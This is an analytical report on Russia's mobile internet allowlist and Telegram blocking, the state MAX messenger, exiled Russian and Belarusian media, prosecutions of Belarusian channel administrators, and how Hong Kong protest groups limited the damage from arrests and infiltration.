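Most mobile use in central Russia is now restricted to the allowlist. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports July 2026 results from the network-monitoring company Vigo, which analysed about a billion mobile sessions. In the Central Federal District, around Moscow, 30.5 per cent of sessions ran without restriction. The share was about 49 per cent in Moscow and about 12 per cent in the Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions, which border Ukraine. The technology news site CNews reported that over 60 per cent of mobile sessions nationwide were restricted between January and June. These are shares of sessions, so they give little information about people who gave up on mobile data and went looking for Wi-Fi.

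The list has grown from 57 websites to more than 900 services. Digital minister Maksut Shadayev said on 12 November that it was close to its technical limit, Kommersant reported. The ministry doesn't publish a single register, and the contents vary by operator and region. A service generally has to keep its servers in Russia and refuse users who hide their addresses, which no exiled newspaper could do safely. Even listed services may not load. In late July, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four big operators.

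Conditions have not eased since. Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026) reported 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, some of them simultaneous across several regions or operators. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in the subject. Wired connections often kept working, but Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) reported that on 23 November people in both cities also complained of problems with home internet and allowlisted sites. Nobody had established the cause.

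#### VPNs

Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPN services by February. It used to detect VPNs by the recognisable way their protocols start a connection. According to Amnezia, its filtering equipment now picks out servers with heavy traffic, scores them on packet sizes, timing and what happens after the connection opens, and blocks them automatically once it finds enough indicators. On government orders, the big marketplaces, banks and the state services portal began restricting customers using a VPN in mid-April, and Apple keeps removing VPN apps from its Russian store.

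The VPNs that survive best disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted browsing, and some present the name of an allowlisted site when they connect. One Russian who travels for work told Pedler that he sometimes tries three or four VPN apps before one gets him out of an allowlist zone. In August the digital ministry told hosting companies to put allowlisted sites on separate ranges of addresses, a plan the FSB had approved, according to The Moscow Times. If the companies comply, a banned service will no longer be able to hide among approved ones at a shared address, which is how Telegram survived in 2018.

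### MAX and the messenger figures

MAX is a messenger built by VK, a Russian social media company whose owners have close ties to the government. Since September 2025 the government has required sellers to preinstall it on phones and tablets. Schools and universities had to move their messages to it, and some users could not open the state services portal without it. It has no end-to-end encryption, and its privacy policy allows the company to pass chat logs, contacts and locations to the authorities. Officials have bought second phones to keep MAX away from their own data.

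| Users in Russia, millions | Telegram | WhatsApp | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, February 2026 | 95.7 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Monthly, June 2026 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 86.2 |
| Daily, June 2026 | 35.4 | 23.6 | 69.0 |

The February figures are from Human Rights Watch, and the June figures are from the audience-research company Mediascope, as reported by Проскура (2026) in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*. In April Domańska wrote that MAX had failed to gain popularity, but by June it had twice Telegram's daily audience. Ведомости's *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 млн пользователей* (2026) put its daily users above 90 million in October. Coercion can evidently get people to use an app, but audience counts don't show whether they say anything that matters on it.

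Other figures show Telegram growing. Digital Budget, an analytics company, counted 91 million monthly users of Telegram's Android app in September 2025 and 114 million a year later, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). The 114 million figure is hard to believe, because Mediascope's June figures imply about 123 million Russians aged 12 and over, and more than nine in ten of them would have to use Telegram on Android. The count may include second phones or several accounts per person. The fall Mediascope recorded also fits better with Antipov's report in October that Telegram channels were publishing 39 per cent more posts but getting much less attention in total. Digital Budget does record a small recovery for WhatsApp in July and August, after a year of losses. Sostav's *WhatsApp впервые за год нарастил аудиторию в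 России* (2026) offers one possible explanation, which is that Apple and Google removed MAX from their stores over the summer.

### What the media did

The outlets that still reach Russians had mostly prepared before April. Many Telegram channels had spent years telling readers to install a VPN, and some of the benefit can be measured. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta calculated that in the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40 per cent of their views and opposition channels lost 17 per cent. Opposition readers already had VPNs because they had needed them since 2022, while pro-government readers had never had a reason to get one.

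Editors have also spread across outlets and platforms. Journalists who left Russia in 2022 set up Novaya Gazeta Europe, a sister paper to Novaya Gazeta, in exile. From the Republics, which covers Russia's ethnic republics from abroad, started last year and built its audience on Instagram, which Russia had blocked three years earlier. Its editor says in the International Press Institute's *Russian independent media navigate Telegram throttling and mobile internet shutdowns* that all its readers therefore had a way round the block from the start, and that losing Telegram did not hurt it. 7x7, an outlet covering civil society in the regions, is rebuilding its monitoring to follow officials who move to state-backed platforms.

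Outlets can also reach readers through their own apps or through mirrors, which are copies of a blocked site at addresses the censor has not yet found. Meduza, the largest exiled outlet, has its own phone app. Reporters Without Borders has for years placed mirrors on large cloud services, hoping that the censor will not block a whole cloud service to remove one newspaper. Telegram relied on the same defence in 2018, but it weakens as the state separates approved addresses from the rest. Conduit's volunteers can also help Russian readers until an allowlist blocks their connections.

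Activists also organised street protests against the blocking. Dmitry Kisiev, who had worked on Boris Nadezhdin's 2024 presidential campaign, called them for 29 March. Organisers planned protests in at least 28 cities, but officials authorised none. Ten days beforehand, police detained Sofya Chepik, who ran the chat of a movement promoting the protests, for a "preventive" talk. On 29 March several dozen people, mostly teenagers, gathered on Bolotnaya Square in Moscow. Police detained 17 people there, two in St Petersburg and one in Voronezh.

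### What they lost

Galina Timchenko, Meduza's chief executive, told IPI that its audience was slowly declining, even among people who know how to use a VPN. Russian government services don't work with a VPN on. A reader has to turn it off to pay the rent, on to read Meduza, and off again to buy a bus ticket, and some get tired of this. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported no major fall in subscribers, but subscriber counts can overstate readership because people who stop opening Telegram seldom unsubscribe. 7x7 expected to lose no more than a tenth of its audience but much of its ability to grow, because people without a VPN would leave Telegram.

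The block also stopped readers from sending material to outlets. Novaya Gazeta Europe's readers had used Telegram to send in pictures of rallies, police stations and military matters, which became almost impossible during throttling and shutdowns. Outlets abroad depend on such material, and losing it damages their reporting before the effect shows up in audience figures.

Money is harder to replace than readers. Mediazona says it has still not recovered its pre-war funding, and it is looking for 7,500 subscribers outside Russia. Novaya Gazeta, which had stayed in Moscow, lost its office and its ability to collect donations in October 2026, and its editors announced soon afterwards that it was closing (Meduza, *‘A big bright lighthouse has been swept away by a murky wave’*, 2026). No circumvention tool would have helped, because the pressure that closed it was on its premises and bank accounts.

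Donations can also endanger donors. Prosecutors have opened at least two criminal cases against people who used rouble cards to give to a fundraiser for political prisoners on 12 June 2023, and more than 7,500 donors could be at risk (Meduza, *More than 7,500 donors to a political prisoner fundraiser could face prosecution*). The donations were more than three years old by then. Bank payment records last much longer than chats and donors can't delete them, so an exiled group that still accepts Russian cards is leaving a record of its donors that the FSB can use.

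### Does blocking drive people to VPNs?

The most careful evidence on this comes from China. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked millions of actions by individual social media users before and after China suddenly blocked Instagram at the end of September 2014. The block led millions of people to get a VPN, which also let them reach sites that China had blocked years earlier. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, and people who had shown no interest in politics began following Chinese activists and reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

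Because the block was sudden and hit an app that people used mainly for photographs, the jump in VPN use is hard to attribute to anything else. The one obvious alternative explanation is the Hong Kong protests, which broke out in the same days and might have sent some people looking for uncensored news. Many users left Instagram, so the study doesn't show that blocking fails. Its finding concerns those whose habit was strong enough that they worked around the block.

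Russian surveys fit this only in part. The independent pollster Levada found that 23 per cent of Russians used a VPN at the start of 2022 and about 25 per cent until 2024, so the blocking of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter hardly changed the figure. Most of what people had lost was available on Telegram. VPN use jumped after the state slowed YouTube, which had no good substitute, and reached 36 per cent by early 2025. Levada found the same share in March 2026, but Re: Russia thinks people were by then reluctant to admit to using a VPN and puts the true share of adults at 45 per cent or more. Domańska puts it at 40 per cent or more. Levada's March poll came before the near-total block of April, so it can't show that block's effect.

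Telegram's daily reach fell by half between January and May, while Instagram and Discord, both blocked, grew, according to BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026). One would expect this if some Telegram users got a VPN and then found that it opened other platforms too. But Telegram's daily reach in June was 28.7 per cent of people over 12, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, somewhat below the share who had told Levada in March that they used a VPN. The simplest explanation is that the block reduced the daily audience to people who already had a tool or could get one quickly, and that newcomers did not replace those who left.

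Russia also avoided China's mistake of blocking suddenly. It took eight months to go from blocking calls to blocking nearly everything, and it offered a replacement from the start, so people could change their habits gradually. Blocking does create new VPN users, mostly when people lose something they enjoy and can't get elsewhere, but an outlet should not count on its own readers being among them.

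### What blocking costs the state

Damage to other services in 2018 helped to end the ban, and the damage in 2026 has been much larger. Moscow businesses lost about a billion roubles (12.5 million dollars) a day during the March shutdown, according to early estimates in OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns*. In a survey by the main industrialists' union, 85 per cent of companies called the restrictions' effects critical or significant. On 3 April the apps of several large banks failed and turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped taking cards, so staff let passengers through free. A security expert blamed the blocking of VPNs. According to a Telegram channel, Roskomnadzor told Russian media to take such reports down, which makes this explanation seem likelier but doesn't prove it.

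Front-line units lost their usual means of coordinating, and state propagandists lost more views than the opposition did. Support for Putin's policies in the state pollster's surveys fell from 75.1 per cent in January to 67.8 in early April, though the war and the economy also contributed. None of this has led the government to reverse course. The allowlist is partly meant to limit the damage, since it usually keeps banks and marketplaces running while everything else is off. Organisations can no longer rely on the government finding a block too damaging, as they could in 2018.

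### One platform or several

Outlets had good reasons to depend on Telegram. Most of the country used it, it showed readers every post in order without an algorithm, and a small team could run one channel well. The same concentration of users had made it the main channel of the protests in Minsk. Publishing on several platforms takes more staff time, and most readers will not follow an outlet to a second platform while the first one works. But the best time to move readers is before the block, because afterwards the announcement reaches only those who can already get round it.

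A Russian outlet on Telegram, Instagram and YouTube loses all three channels when a reader's VPN fails, so a backup is much more useful if it fails for a different reason. Email is one candidate. Mail.ru and Yandex services were on the first allowlist, so a newsletter sent to a Russian mailbox would probably arrive even during a mobile shutdown. But the FSB can demand the contents of the mail server, which would show the newsletter alongside the reader's name. Sending only to foreign mailboxes is safer but reaches fewer people. Either way, pages should be small, because little but text loads during many disruptions.

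MAX is the wrong place to ask readers to follow anything. It is useful for little more than watching officials, which an outlet can do from a separate phone that holds nothing else.

The Telegram block gave several warnings, some of them early enough to act on:

- **Calls stopped working** in August 2025, eight months before the near-total block.
- **The state made its own replacement compulsory.** Preinstallation of MAX began in September 2025, and orders to schools and housing managers followed.
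- **Some regions lost the app first.** The south did in October 2025, and an outlet with readers there could have seen its views drop.
- **The security service opened a criminal case** that looked into Durov's actions in February 2026, in the same month as the official slowdown.
- **Newspapers printed a date.** By 12 March Russian media were reporting a full block planned for April.

An outlet that waited for the access figures would have had about two weeks' warning. The first three signs gave half a year or more, and an outlet that saw two of them together had enough reason to start moving its most committed readers. But these signs were identified in hindsight from one campaign in one country, and a state that has to act in a hurry, as Iran did in January, may show none of them.

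## Keeping channels running when editors are arrested in Belarus

Russia has mostly tried to separate exiled outlets from their readers, while Belarus has also arrested the people who publish. In June 2020, before that year's election, police arrested several administrators of public Telegram channels, as Wijermars and Lokot note in *Is Telegram a “harbinger of freedom”?* (2022). Ihar Losik, who ran Belarus Golovnogo Mozga, a channel among the largest, was in prison when the protests began. His channel and the others kept publishing, and for some weeks a handful of editors helped steer the largest demonstrations the country had seen.

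### Preparing before the shutdown

The two-hour test shutdown of 19 June gave about seven weeks' warning, which independent media, Telegram channels and public figures used to tell people to install a VPN and open a Telegram account. Rudnik cites an estimate that one Belarusian in five was using a VPN two weeks before the vote. The advice also brought readers to the channels. NEXTA Live, the biggest, grew from 300,000 to 1.5 million subscribers in about three weeks. On 8 August, the day before the election, NEXTA posted instructions for people facing arrest.

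People who had no VPN when the cut came had far fewer options. Wijermars and Lokot read 15,755 messages that users of the main public chat for Minsk wrote on 9 and 10 August. People without a VPN could not reach the app stores, and other downloads were very slow. Often they could use only proxies that carry Telegram's traffic and no other. The chat's administrators and NEXTA Live kept posting links to new proxies.

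### Editors abroad and a team of ten

NEXTA ran its office from Warsaw, and some editors of the other big channels lived in Poland or Lithuania. Zubr, a volunteer project that recorded election violations, moved its team abroad for security reasons. Police in Minsk could not raid them, and an internet shutdown in Belarus did not cut them off from Telegram. They depended on people in the street, who sent them news mostly through bots.

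An editor of four channels told Rudnik that the work needed a media company with 100 employees, but that security risks kept the team to about ten. Some of them ran several channels, partly because they had taken over Losik's. The editor did not explain how they kept control of his channel. Someone else must have had administrator rights or access to his account before his arrest. If a channel had only one administrator and nobody else could use that account, no one could have taken it over this way.

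A small team is easier to vet, but each arrest harms it more. If police arrest an editor who runs four channels, they can get into all four. Rudnik's interviewees described night work, irregular hours and a heavy sense of responsibility for people in the street, which a team can bear for a few weeks but hardly for years.

The Black Book of Belarus, a project that published the identities of security officers, judges and officials, shows why the editors were wary of recruiting. An officer of GUBAZIK, the interior ministry's organised crime department, worked inside the project from October 2020 to May 2021 and controlled part of its communications, according to Dissidentby and Human Constanta. In May 2021 police also got into members' accounts and correspondence through the computer of a detained participant, Sofia Sapega. Courts convicted at least 37 people in the case and sentenced many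 of them to up to ten years. A larger team at the Telegram channels would have produced better journalism, but it would also have given police more chances to plant an officer or get in through a detained member's computer.

### A closed chat planned the marches

Rudnik found a closed Telegram chat in which 10 to 20 politicians, journalists, editors and bloggers chose where a march would go, when it would start and what its theme would be, although observers often describe the Belarusian protests as leaderless. NEXTA usually published the call first because it had the most subscribers, and the other channels reposted it at once. A small circle of politicians also came up with the plan to gather at polling stations at eight in the evening on 9 August and asked the channels to spread it.

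Even so, the planning was improvised. One editor said that on some Fridays nobody knew where Sunday's march would go. Participants organised other actions themselves. Two marketing specialists used Twitter to invite women to help organise marches against police violence, and about 10,000 joined their Telegram group in a day. The women then arranged the marches without the founders moderating.

Four interviewees described the planning chat, so it almost certainly existed. Its importance is harder to judge, because organisers are more likely than others to remember protests as organised. Several interviewees also said that crowds decided a lot for themselves once they had gathered, rather than simply following the channels.

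The arrangement was a security risk because a police officer in that chat would have known the route before anyone else and could have identified most of the people able to change it. Nothing in Rudnik's interviews suggests that the police got in.

### Publishing without checking

The bots received more messages than the editors could read. One editor recalled thousands of messages every ten minutes, and said that from 9 to 11 August "we had no verification at all". A new post went out about every 15 seconds. Normally the editors checked a report against other sources and asked colleagues at other channels whether they had received it too. Asking colleagues catches a mistake by one witness, but does little against someone who sends the same false report to every channel.

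Members of the Minsk chat were sceptical of one another and asked for photographs or video, though the bad connection made these hard to send. They did not question information from NEXTA Live. The channel was therefore publishing unchecked reports to readers who trusted it, in the days when a wrong report about police positions could do most harm. By about October the state was sending in false reports. Administrators interviewed for van Hooft's (2024) master's thesis, *A ‘Telegram Revolution’*, recalled pictures of police where there were none, and calls to gather where officers were waiting.

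Holas, the volunteer project that ran an alternative vote count, handled its volume better. It asked voters to photograph their ballots and trained neural networks to read the chosen candidate and look for two officials' signatures. People settled the doubtful cases. Its representative said that checking by hand would have taken more than 1,000 people. Software could check the ballots because they all look much alike, but street reports have no fixed form, and the editors found no way to automate the decision to publish one.

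### What the survey and the tracing can show

*There's more to Belarus's 'Telegram Revolution' than a cellphone app* (Lokot, Onuch and colleagues, 2020) drew partly on an online survey of 12,000 adults by the MOBILISE research project, with data from 17 August. Of those who had protested in person, 85 per cent said they used Telegram. That doesn't show that Telegram brought them out, since about 80 per cent also used Facebook every day and 70 per cent used Viber, the country's main messenger before the election.

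The same survey contains evidence against the idea of a Telegram revolution. Over 60 per cent of protesters said they relied only on word of mouth while the internet was down. Of those who first joined after 10 August, more than 80 per cent did so after seeing protesters in the street. People also pasted printed leaflets about police violence and strikes on the walls of apartment blocks. Respondents were answering from memory, but only days after the events. A larger problem is that an online survey misses people without an internet connection, and many of the roughly 7,000 people police arrested in the first week probably could not respond.

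The other evidence came from tracing activity in public protest chats. On the evening of 11 August, during the shutdown, 45 per cent of the users of key local chats were online. Tracing records what accounts did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But it covers only people who had already joined a protest chat, and it doesn't show why they were online. An account in a Minsk chat could also belong to an emigrant or a police officer. Lokot and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary evening, so it's unclear how much the shutdown had reduced that share.

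The two results are compatible because chat members were the best-prepared part of the population and a good share of them got online, while most protesters were offline and heard the news from someone else. One connected person could inform a whole building. The channels probably reached more people in those three days than the number of phones that loaded them, though neither method can measure how many.

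### Why Telegram stayed reachable

Telegram had added rotating proxy servers and ways of disguising its traffic to survive Russia's 2018 ban. On 10 August, Pavel Durov announced that the company had switched these tools on for Belarus, but warned that the connection was still very unstable because the internet was at times completely off.

The sources disagree about whether people also needed a VPN. Lokot and colleagues write that Telegram did not require one and that few ordinary citizens knew how to use one, while Rudnik writes that the channels were by then available mostly through a VPN. Messages sent at the time in the Minsk chat support something in between. On 9 August people recommended many VPNs to each other, but by the 10th they had narrowed the list to Psiphon and the proxies made for Telegram, which seem to have lasted best. Users can set up such a proxy inside the app without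 installing anything else, so many people probably connected without a VPN, though they still needed help. Everyone writing in the chat had managed to connect, however, so it doesn't show which methods failed completely.

Telegram also held up better than other services for distributing information. On election day, Holas's Telegram bot appears to have been more stable than its website or Viber bot.

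All this depended on some internet traffic still crossing the border. Telegram's proxies would not have worked during a shutdown as thorough as Iran's in January 2026.

### Depending on one company

Telegram openly sided with the protesters. On 15 August it added a Belarusian-language version and stickers with the opposition's white-red-white flag. On 30 September it let group administrators hide their names, and its announcement linked to a report on the Belarusian protests. Hiding names was useful, but the option came more than seven weeks after the election, when police had already detained administrators.

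A dispute in October 2020 showed how much the channels depended on decisions made outside Belarus, both by Telegram and by Apple, which distributed its app on iPhones. Acting on a complaint from the Belarusian authorities, Apple asked Telegram to close three channels that exposed security officers. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, polled Belarusian users, reported that over 94 per cent wanted the channels left alone, and kept them up. He also said that Apple would probably block them on iPhones anyway.

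Telegram users could not check what the company did with their data. Telegram stores details such as IP addresses, devices and past usernames, and had not adopted the transparency measures of some competitors. Wijermars and Lokot found no direct evidence that Belarus had asked for user data in 2020, but this is weak reassurance because Telegram discloses so little. Users of the Minsk chat were still positive about Telegram and about Durov, whose name came up 26 times in two months. On the evening of 10 August, people in the chat posted addresses for safe shelter and the entry codes of apartment buildings, even though the chat was public and some members had already warned that the authorities were watching it.

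Keeping Telegram available to protesters also kept it available to the police, who could join the same chats. Officers could also identify people without the company's help. Rudnik describes detentions in which police started from a phone number, found the matching Telegram identity and then looked at which groups and channels it belonged to. Van Hooft's interviewees mentioned an app that exports whole chats, including messages from people who have since left or deleted their accounts. Users can hide their phone numbers themselves, but only Telegram can make sure that deleting an account also deletes its old messages. The administrators thought Telegram should do more for users in repressive countries.

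The protesters had, in effect, relied on the opinions of one man, Durov. Telegram owed much of its reputation to his refusal to hand data to Russia in 2018, and in August 2024 French police arrested him over the platform's lack of moderation. Telegram was probably the right choice for administrators that week in 2020, because it worked when nearly everything else was down. But it was a mistake to leave years of messages and memberships there after the protests had faded.

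### What prosecution did to the channels

The state had designated 107 Telegram channels extremist by 24 July 2021, among them the Minsk chat that Wijermars and Lokot studied. Anyone who shared content from these channels risked a fine, community service or detention. By the end of 2025 the authorities had also declared 43 media outlets "extremist formations", which makes involvement in their work a crime. Staff could be liable even if they had left before the designation.

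Courts treat ordinary moderation as leadership. The administrator of one neighbourhood chat had deleted messages and kept out pro-government provocateurs, and the court ruled that this amounted to directing the members' extremist activity. The owner of a chat that lawyers used to coordinate their work was sentenced to eight years. ARTICLE 19 and Human Constanta's *Belarus* (2025) also describes repeated harsh sentences for administering online platforms. Administrators remained at risk after closing their chats, and police pursued some neighbourhood administrators years after they had stopped running them.

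Readers and contributors were also at risk. Police detained at least 39 people for registering with Peramoha ("Victory"), a bot that collected the contacts of people willing to protest later, although most of its users had only pressed the start button. The exiled news site Charter 97 reported on 3 December 2026 that the breach of the bot behind the monitoring channel Belaruski Hajun had led to at least 237 convictions.

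The rights group Viasna counted at least 10,058 people facing politically motivated criminal prosecution between 2020 and the end of August 2026, according to Reform.news' *Viasna*. Courts had convicted at least 8,696 of them, some in their absence. The count was 9,594 at the end of March, according to EUAA's *Use of the legal system against government critics*, so it rose by about 90 a month between March and August. Some of the added cases may be older ones that Viasna had only just discovered.

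Dissidentby's separate count, which shows the trend by year, appears in *“Belpol”: Half a million people repressed in Belarus since May 2020*, an article on a report that the organisation Belpol presented in Vilnius this May.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New political criminal cases | 190 | 1,595 | 2,363 | 1,582 | 1,761 | 1,346 | 314 |
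| Releases | 0 | 75 | 258 | 618 | 813 | 606 | 309 |

Prosecutions peaked in 2022, long after the marches had ended, and in 2025 there were still seven times as many new cases as in 2020. The decline since the peak may be smaller than it appears, because in 2024 the authorities began hiding information about hearings and verdicts. In Pozirk's *Rights groups* (2026), Belarusian organisations say the system has become more covert, and Belsat's *Hidden repression* covers a Viasna report on the change.

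The number of political prisoners fell from 1,141 at the end of February to 889 at the end of August, largely because the United States and other countries negotiated releases. Pozirk's *Rights defenders appeal for help locating political prisoners* (2026) reports that Viasna could not locate 139 of them in November, or 15.7 per cent of the total. That implies about 885 prisoners, nearly the same as in August.

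Dissidentby and Human Constanta count 3,476 criminal cases over online activity. Most concern opinions on social media (2,799 people), while 997 involve online activism or digital initiatives. Their report once gives 3,476 as the number of people convicted, but the EUAA reads it as cases. The authorities also opened at least 8,687 administrative cases for distributing extremist material. A reader's comment has therefore led to court far more often than running a channel has, though commenters far outnumber administrators.

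Counts of the official list of extremist materials also conflict. Van Hooft gives 3,323 entries in May 2023, Dissidentby and Human Constanta give 1,846 for 2025, and Viasna gives more than 10,000 in August 2026. The sources may be counting different units, since one court ruling can add several items.

### Publishing from exile

Van Hooft interviewed five administrators of news and human rights channels, all working from the European Union for organisations that Belarus had labelled extremist. One estimated that at least 99 per cent of the people creating political content were abroad. After being labelled extremist, one organisation lost about 20 per cent of its subscribers and another 60 per cent. The first organisation said NEXTA lost more than 20 per cent.

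These losses overstate the fall in readership, because administrators told people in Belarus to unsubscribe. A reader can search for a channel, read it and delete the search history, leaving no subscription for an officer to find. Administrators also noticed jumps in readership during major events, which suggests that people still knew where to look, but they described fatigue after years of bad news without change. The interviews cover the period to September 2023 and the percentages are the administrators' own, so the present audience could be much smaller or larger.

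Channels switched off comments and left only emoji reactions to protect readers. One organisation told its main source inside Belarus to stop taking photographs, and only two of its staff know who the source is. Others delay news so that police cannot link it to someone who attended a particular trial. Some sources pass information to a friend abroad, who writes to the channel. One organisation also uses another name to run Instagram and Facebook accounts that the state has not labelled. Readers can follow those more safely, but they can't easily tell whose news they are reading.

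The state can still put pressure on exiles through people at home. Officials have told prisoners that their treatment could depend on what their friends in the media do. Losik's wife, Darya, was sentenced to two years in prison for an interview with Belsat, a broadcaster based in Poland, and two mothers of political prisoners were sentenced to three years or more for interviews with the same outlet. Quoting people in Belarus can therefore endanger them even when an exiled editor follows every security rule.

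The Belarusian authorities can also reach editors in exile. In November 2020 the KGB put Raman Protasevich and Stsiapan Putsila, the administrators of NEXTA Live, on its list of people involved in terrorism. On 23 May 2021 Protasevich was flying from Athens to Vilnius when the authorities diverted his plane to Minsk on false pretences and arrested him. A flight between two EU capitals would have looked safe, but this one crossed Belarusian airspace. More than 5,000 Belarusians are now on a wanted list shared by Russia and other former Soviet states, so some of them could be arrested while travelling even if no one diverts their plane. The security services also hack exiles' email and social media accounts, according to EUAA's *Operational methods and surveillance*, and rights groups have noted more attempts to recruit exiles.

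News publishing has survived the repression. Charter 97, Pozirk, Reform.news and Belsat were all publishing in 2026, and Pozirk runs accounts on Telegram, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. These outlets still reach readers, though fewer than before. Anonymity is much weaker, because readers' safety depends on remembering to clear their phones every time. Reform.news warns readers in Belarus not to comment on its website without a VPN.

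The coordinating half of the 2020 network has mostly gone. Most neighbourhood groups have closed or fallen silent, Peramoha shut down in 2025, and none of van Hooft's interviewees still saw Telegram as a place to organise. The outlets that remain are not enough to say the network survived. The exception is small private groups, where people still raise money for prisoners' families or learn Belarusian together. These groups have no public channel or subscriber count, which is probably why they still exist, and is also why outsiders can't tell how many there are.

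## Limiting the damage of an arrest or an infiltrator in Hong Kong

Many of the people running Belarus's big channels were out of reach of the police, and colleagues could take over a channel when its editor went to prison. Hong Kong's protesters were mostly in the city, where police arrested about a thousand people a month in the second half of 2019. The protesters kept their plans in chats on the phones they carried into the street, so when police arrested someone, they could see everyone that person had been talking to.

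Ivan Ip's arrest showed how much an arrest could expose within days of the first big marches. Police came to the 22-year-old student's home with a search warrant on the evening of 11 June 2019, the night before a mass protest. He was an administrator of International Waters, a Telegram group with 20,000 to 30,000 members. In Global Voices' *In Hong Kong, authorities arrest the administrator of a Telegram protest group* (2019), he said that officers made him unlock his phone and export the member list, obtained all the group's messages, and asked who else ran it. He said he had only passed on public information, such as lists of striking schools. Police confirmed arresting a 22-year-old man but did not respond to questions about his account, according to Reuters' *Fate of 24 arrested Hong Kong protesters hangs in balance*.

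The list probably did not give the police 20,000 names, because Telegram lets users choose a pseudonym and hide their phone number, but members who had done neither lacked that protection. The other administrators shut the group down, and the news spread beyond it. A student in a different group told Euronews (2019), "I left the group and changed all my privacy settings."

### The interviews

Most of what is known about how protesters handled this risk comes from interviews by Albrecht and colleagues. The researchers approached more than 60 people and interviewed 11. They began with publicly known figures, which produced three interviews, and then worked through two local intermediaries who passed on their contact details. One researcher spoke to each participant remotely, in English, for between 39 and 87 minutes, from December 2019 to July 2020, and took notes instead of recording. Seven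 of the 11 had been on the front line.

The researchers believe that more interviews would have added little, because the later ones fitted the themes they already had. That is plausible for habits nearly everyone described, such as checking on friends during a march. But the two intermediaries who helped find participants may have led the researchers to people with similar habits, and "all participants" means at most 11 people. The participants also described their own groups' precautions, and the study had no police records to show which precautions worked.

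### Large groups and small ones

The protesters used two kinds of group. The large Telegram groups had as many as 50,000 members, including police, and offered anonymity but no secrecy. Some participants said people tried to disrupt these groups, with little effect.

Protesters used these groups to decide things quickly, often by anonymous poll. A poll on where to go next could draw several thousand votes, and the crowd moved before police could make much use of the result. The same people had stopped planning street actions on the LIHKG forum, where discussion was slower and police were also reading. Nobody could tell who was voting in the polls, and the whole crowd rarely followed the winning option. Participants thought voting spread the risk of arrest among everyone who voted. This may have protected the voters, but it did little for the administrators who ran the polls.

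Small groups had between five and 30 members and were meant to be confidential. Newcomers usually had to meet the others on the street first, and some groups took weeks or months to admit them. One participant wanted newcomers "to work with us in the field several times first". Another checked whether they chanted the right slogans. Protesters in 2014 had checked strangers' Facebook profiles, but pseudonyms on Telegram ended that, so meeting in person became the main test.

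Groups made exceptions. If some members had not met a useful newcomer, another could vouch for the person, and the group would briefly discuss it and decide. One participant belonged to a Telegram group of 26, of whom only six had met and formed a team, with a separate WhatsApp group. One careless admission could expose all 26. Even a strict rule would not stop an officer willing to spend weeks at the front, and in Belarus an officer worked inside the Black Book project for seven months. Meeting in person makes infiltration take more time and effort, which matters most when police have many groups to infiltrate.

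Protesters also separated their identities by carrying a second phone with its own SIM card to marches and keeping protest accounts apart from the ones their families used. Several protesters sometimes shared one account so that others would take them for one person. As a result, an officer in a large group saw mostly pseudonyms, and a phone seized at the front exposed perhaps 30 people in each small group on it.

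### What a group did when someone disappeared

The methods varied from group to group, but the sequence was much the same:

1. Before going out, a member set up a way to raise the alarm. Some shared their live location through WhatsApp or Life360, an app made for families. Others wrote a Telegram message to be sent later and cancelled it once they were safe. Telegram holds such messages on its servers, so they go out even if the phone is off.
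2. Members who stayed behind kept watch. One participant texted friends every hour to ask if they were safe. If somebody vanished from the map with battery left, the group called, searched on the ground and then checked the last location.
3. After two or three hours without an answer, the group assumed an arrest.
4. An administrator removed the person's account and deleted the group's messages for all members, which was meant to wipe them from the seized phone as well.
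5. Other members arranged a lawyer.

The hourly check could leave police with a phone for up to four hours before anyone deleted anything. If they arrested someone just after a reply, the next text might be an hour away and the alarm another two or three hours after that. A scheduled message can raise the alarm sooner, but if the deadline is tight, someone who is just late home will also trigger the deletion.

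Deletion also works only if the seized phone stays online, because the instruction to delete arrives over the internet. An officer who switches the phone to flight mode, or puts it in a bag that blocks radio signals, keeps everything on it. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the method becomes less reliable as more groups use it, because police learn to expect it. Deletion can't take back anything an infiltrator has already photographed.

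Messages that disappear after a set time avoid part of this problem, because each phone deletes its own copy without outside instruction. The police can then read only the messages that have not yet expired. In 2019 Telegram offered this only in one-to-one "secret chats", so its groups had to rely on somebody noticing the arrest. *Creating and Managing Signal Groups*, a guide by the American digital rights organisation EFF, suggests a timer of a day or a week for sensitive chats. A group that plans one march at a time loses little by using a one-day timer.

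The EFF guide also recommends talking to a lawyer before changing a chat's settings when police have seized a member's phone. It doesn't say why, but a court might treat deleting messages at that point as destroying evidence. A deletion timer set months earlier is probably easier to defend than a mass deletion an hour after an arrest. Hong Kong's groups either accepted that legal risk or did not know about it.

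Groups that shared their locations through Life360 or WhatsApp could not delete the record from an arrested member's phone, because neither app allowed it. An hourly text leaves much less information on the phone, but the group takes longer to learn of an arrest.

The researchers proposed reducing the data and access people carry into the street on their phones. While someone was out, the app could delete messages faster, hide the member list, show only pseudonyms and withdraw administrator rights. Members elsewhere would each hold part of a key, and together they could later restore full access. A delay in raising the alarm would then be much less dangerous, because the phone would have little on it when police took it. A group can get some of the benefit now by giving people at the front a phone whose account is in only one chat and has no administrator rights.

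### The people who ran the groups

Observers called the movement leaderless, though one participant described it as "flat but not leaderless". Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the real leaders were the administrators of the chat groups, who worked under pseudonyms. No participant used those words, but several described administrators organising medical help, legal help and transport, deciding who could join, and connecting groups that had no other link.

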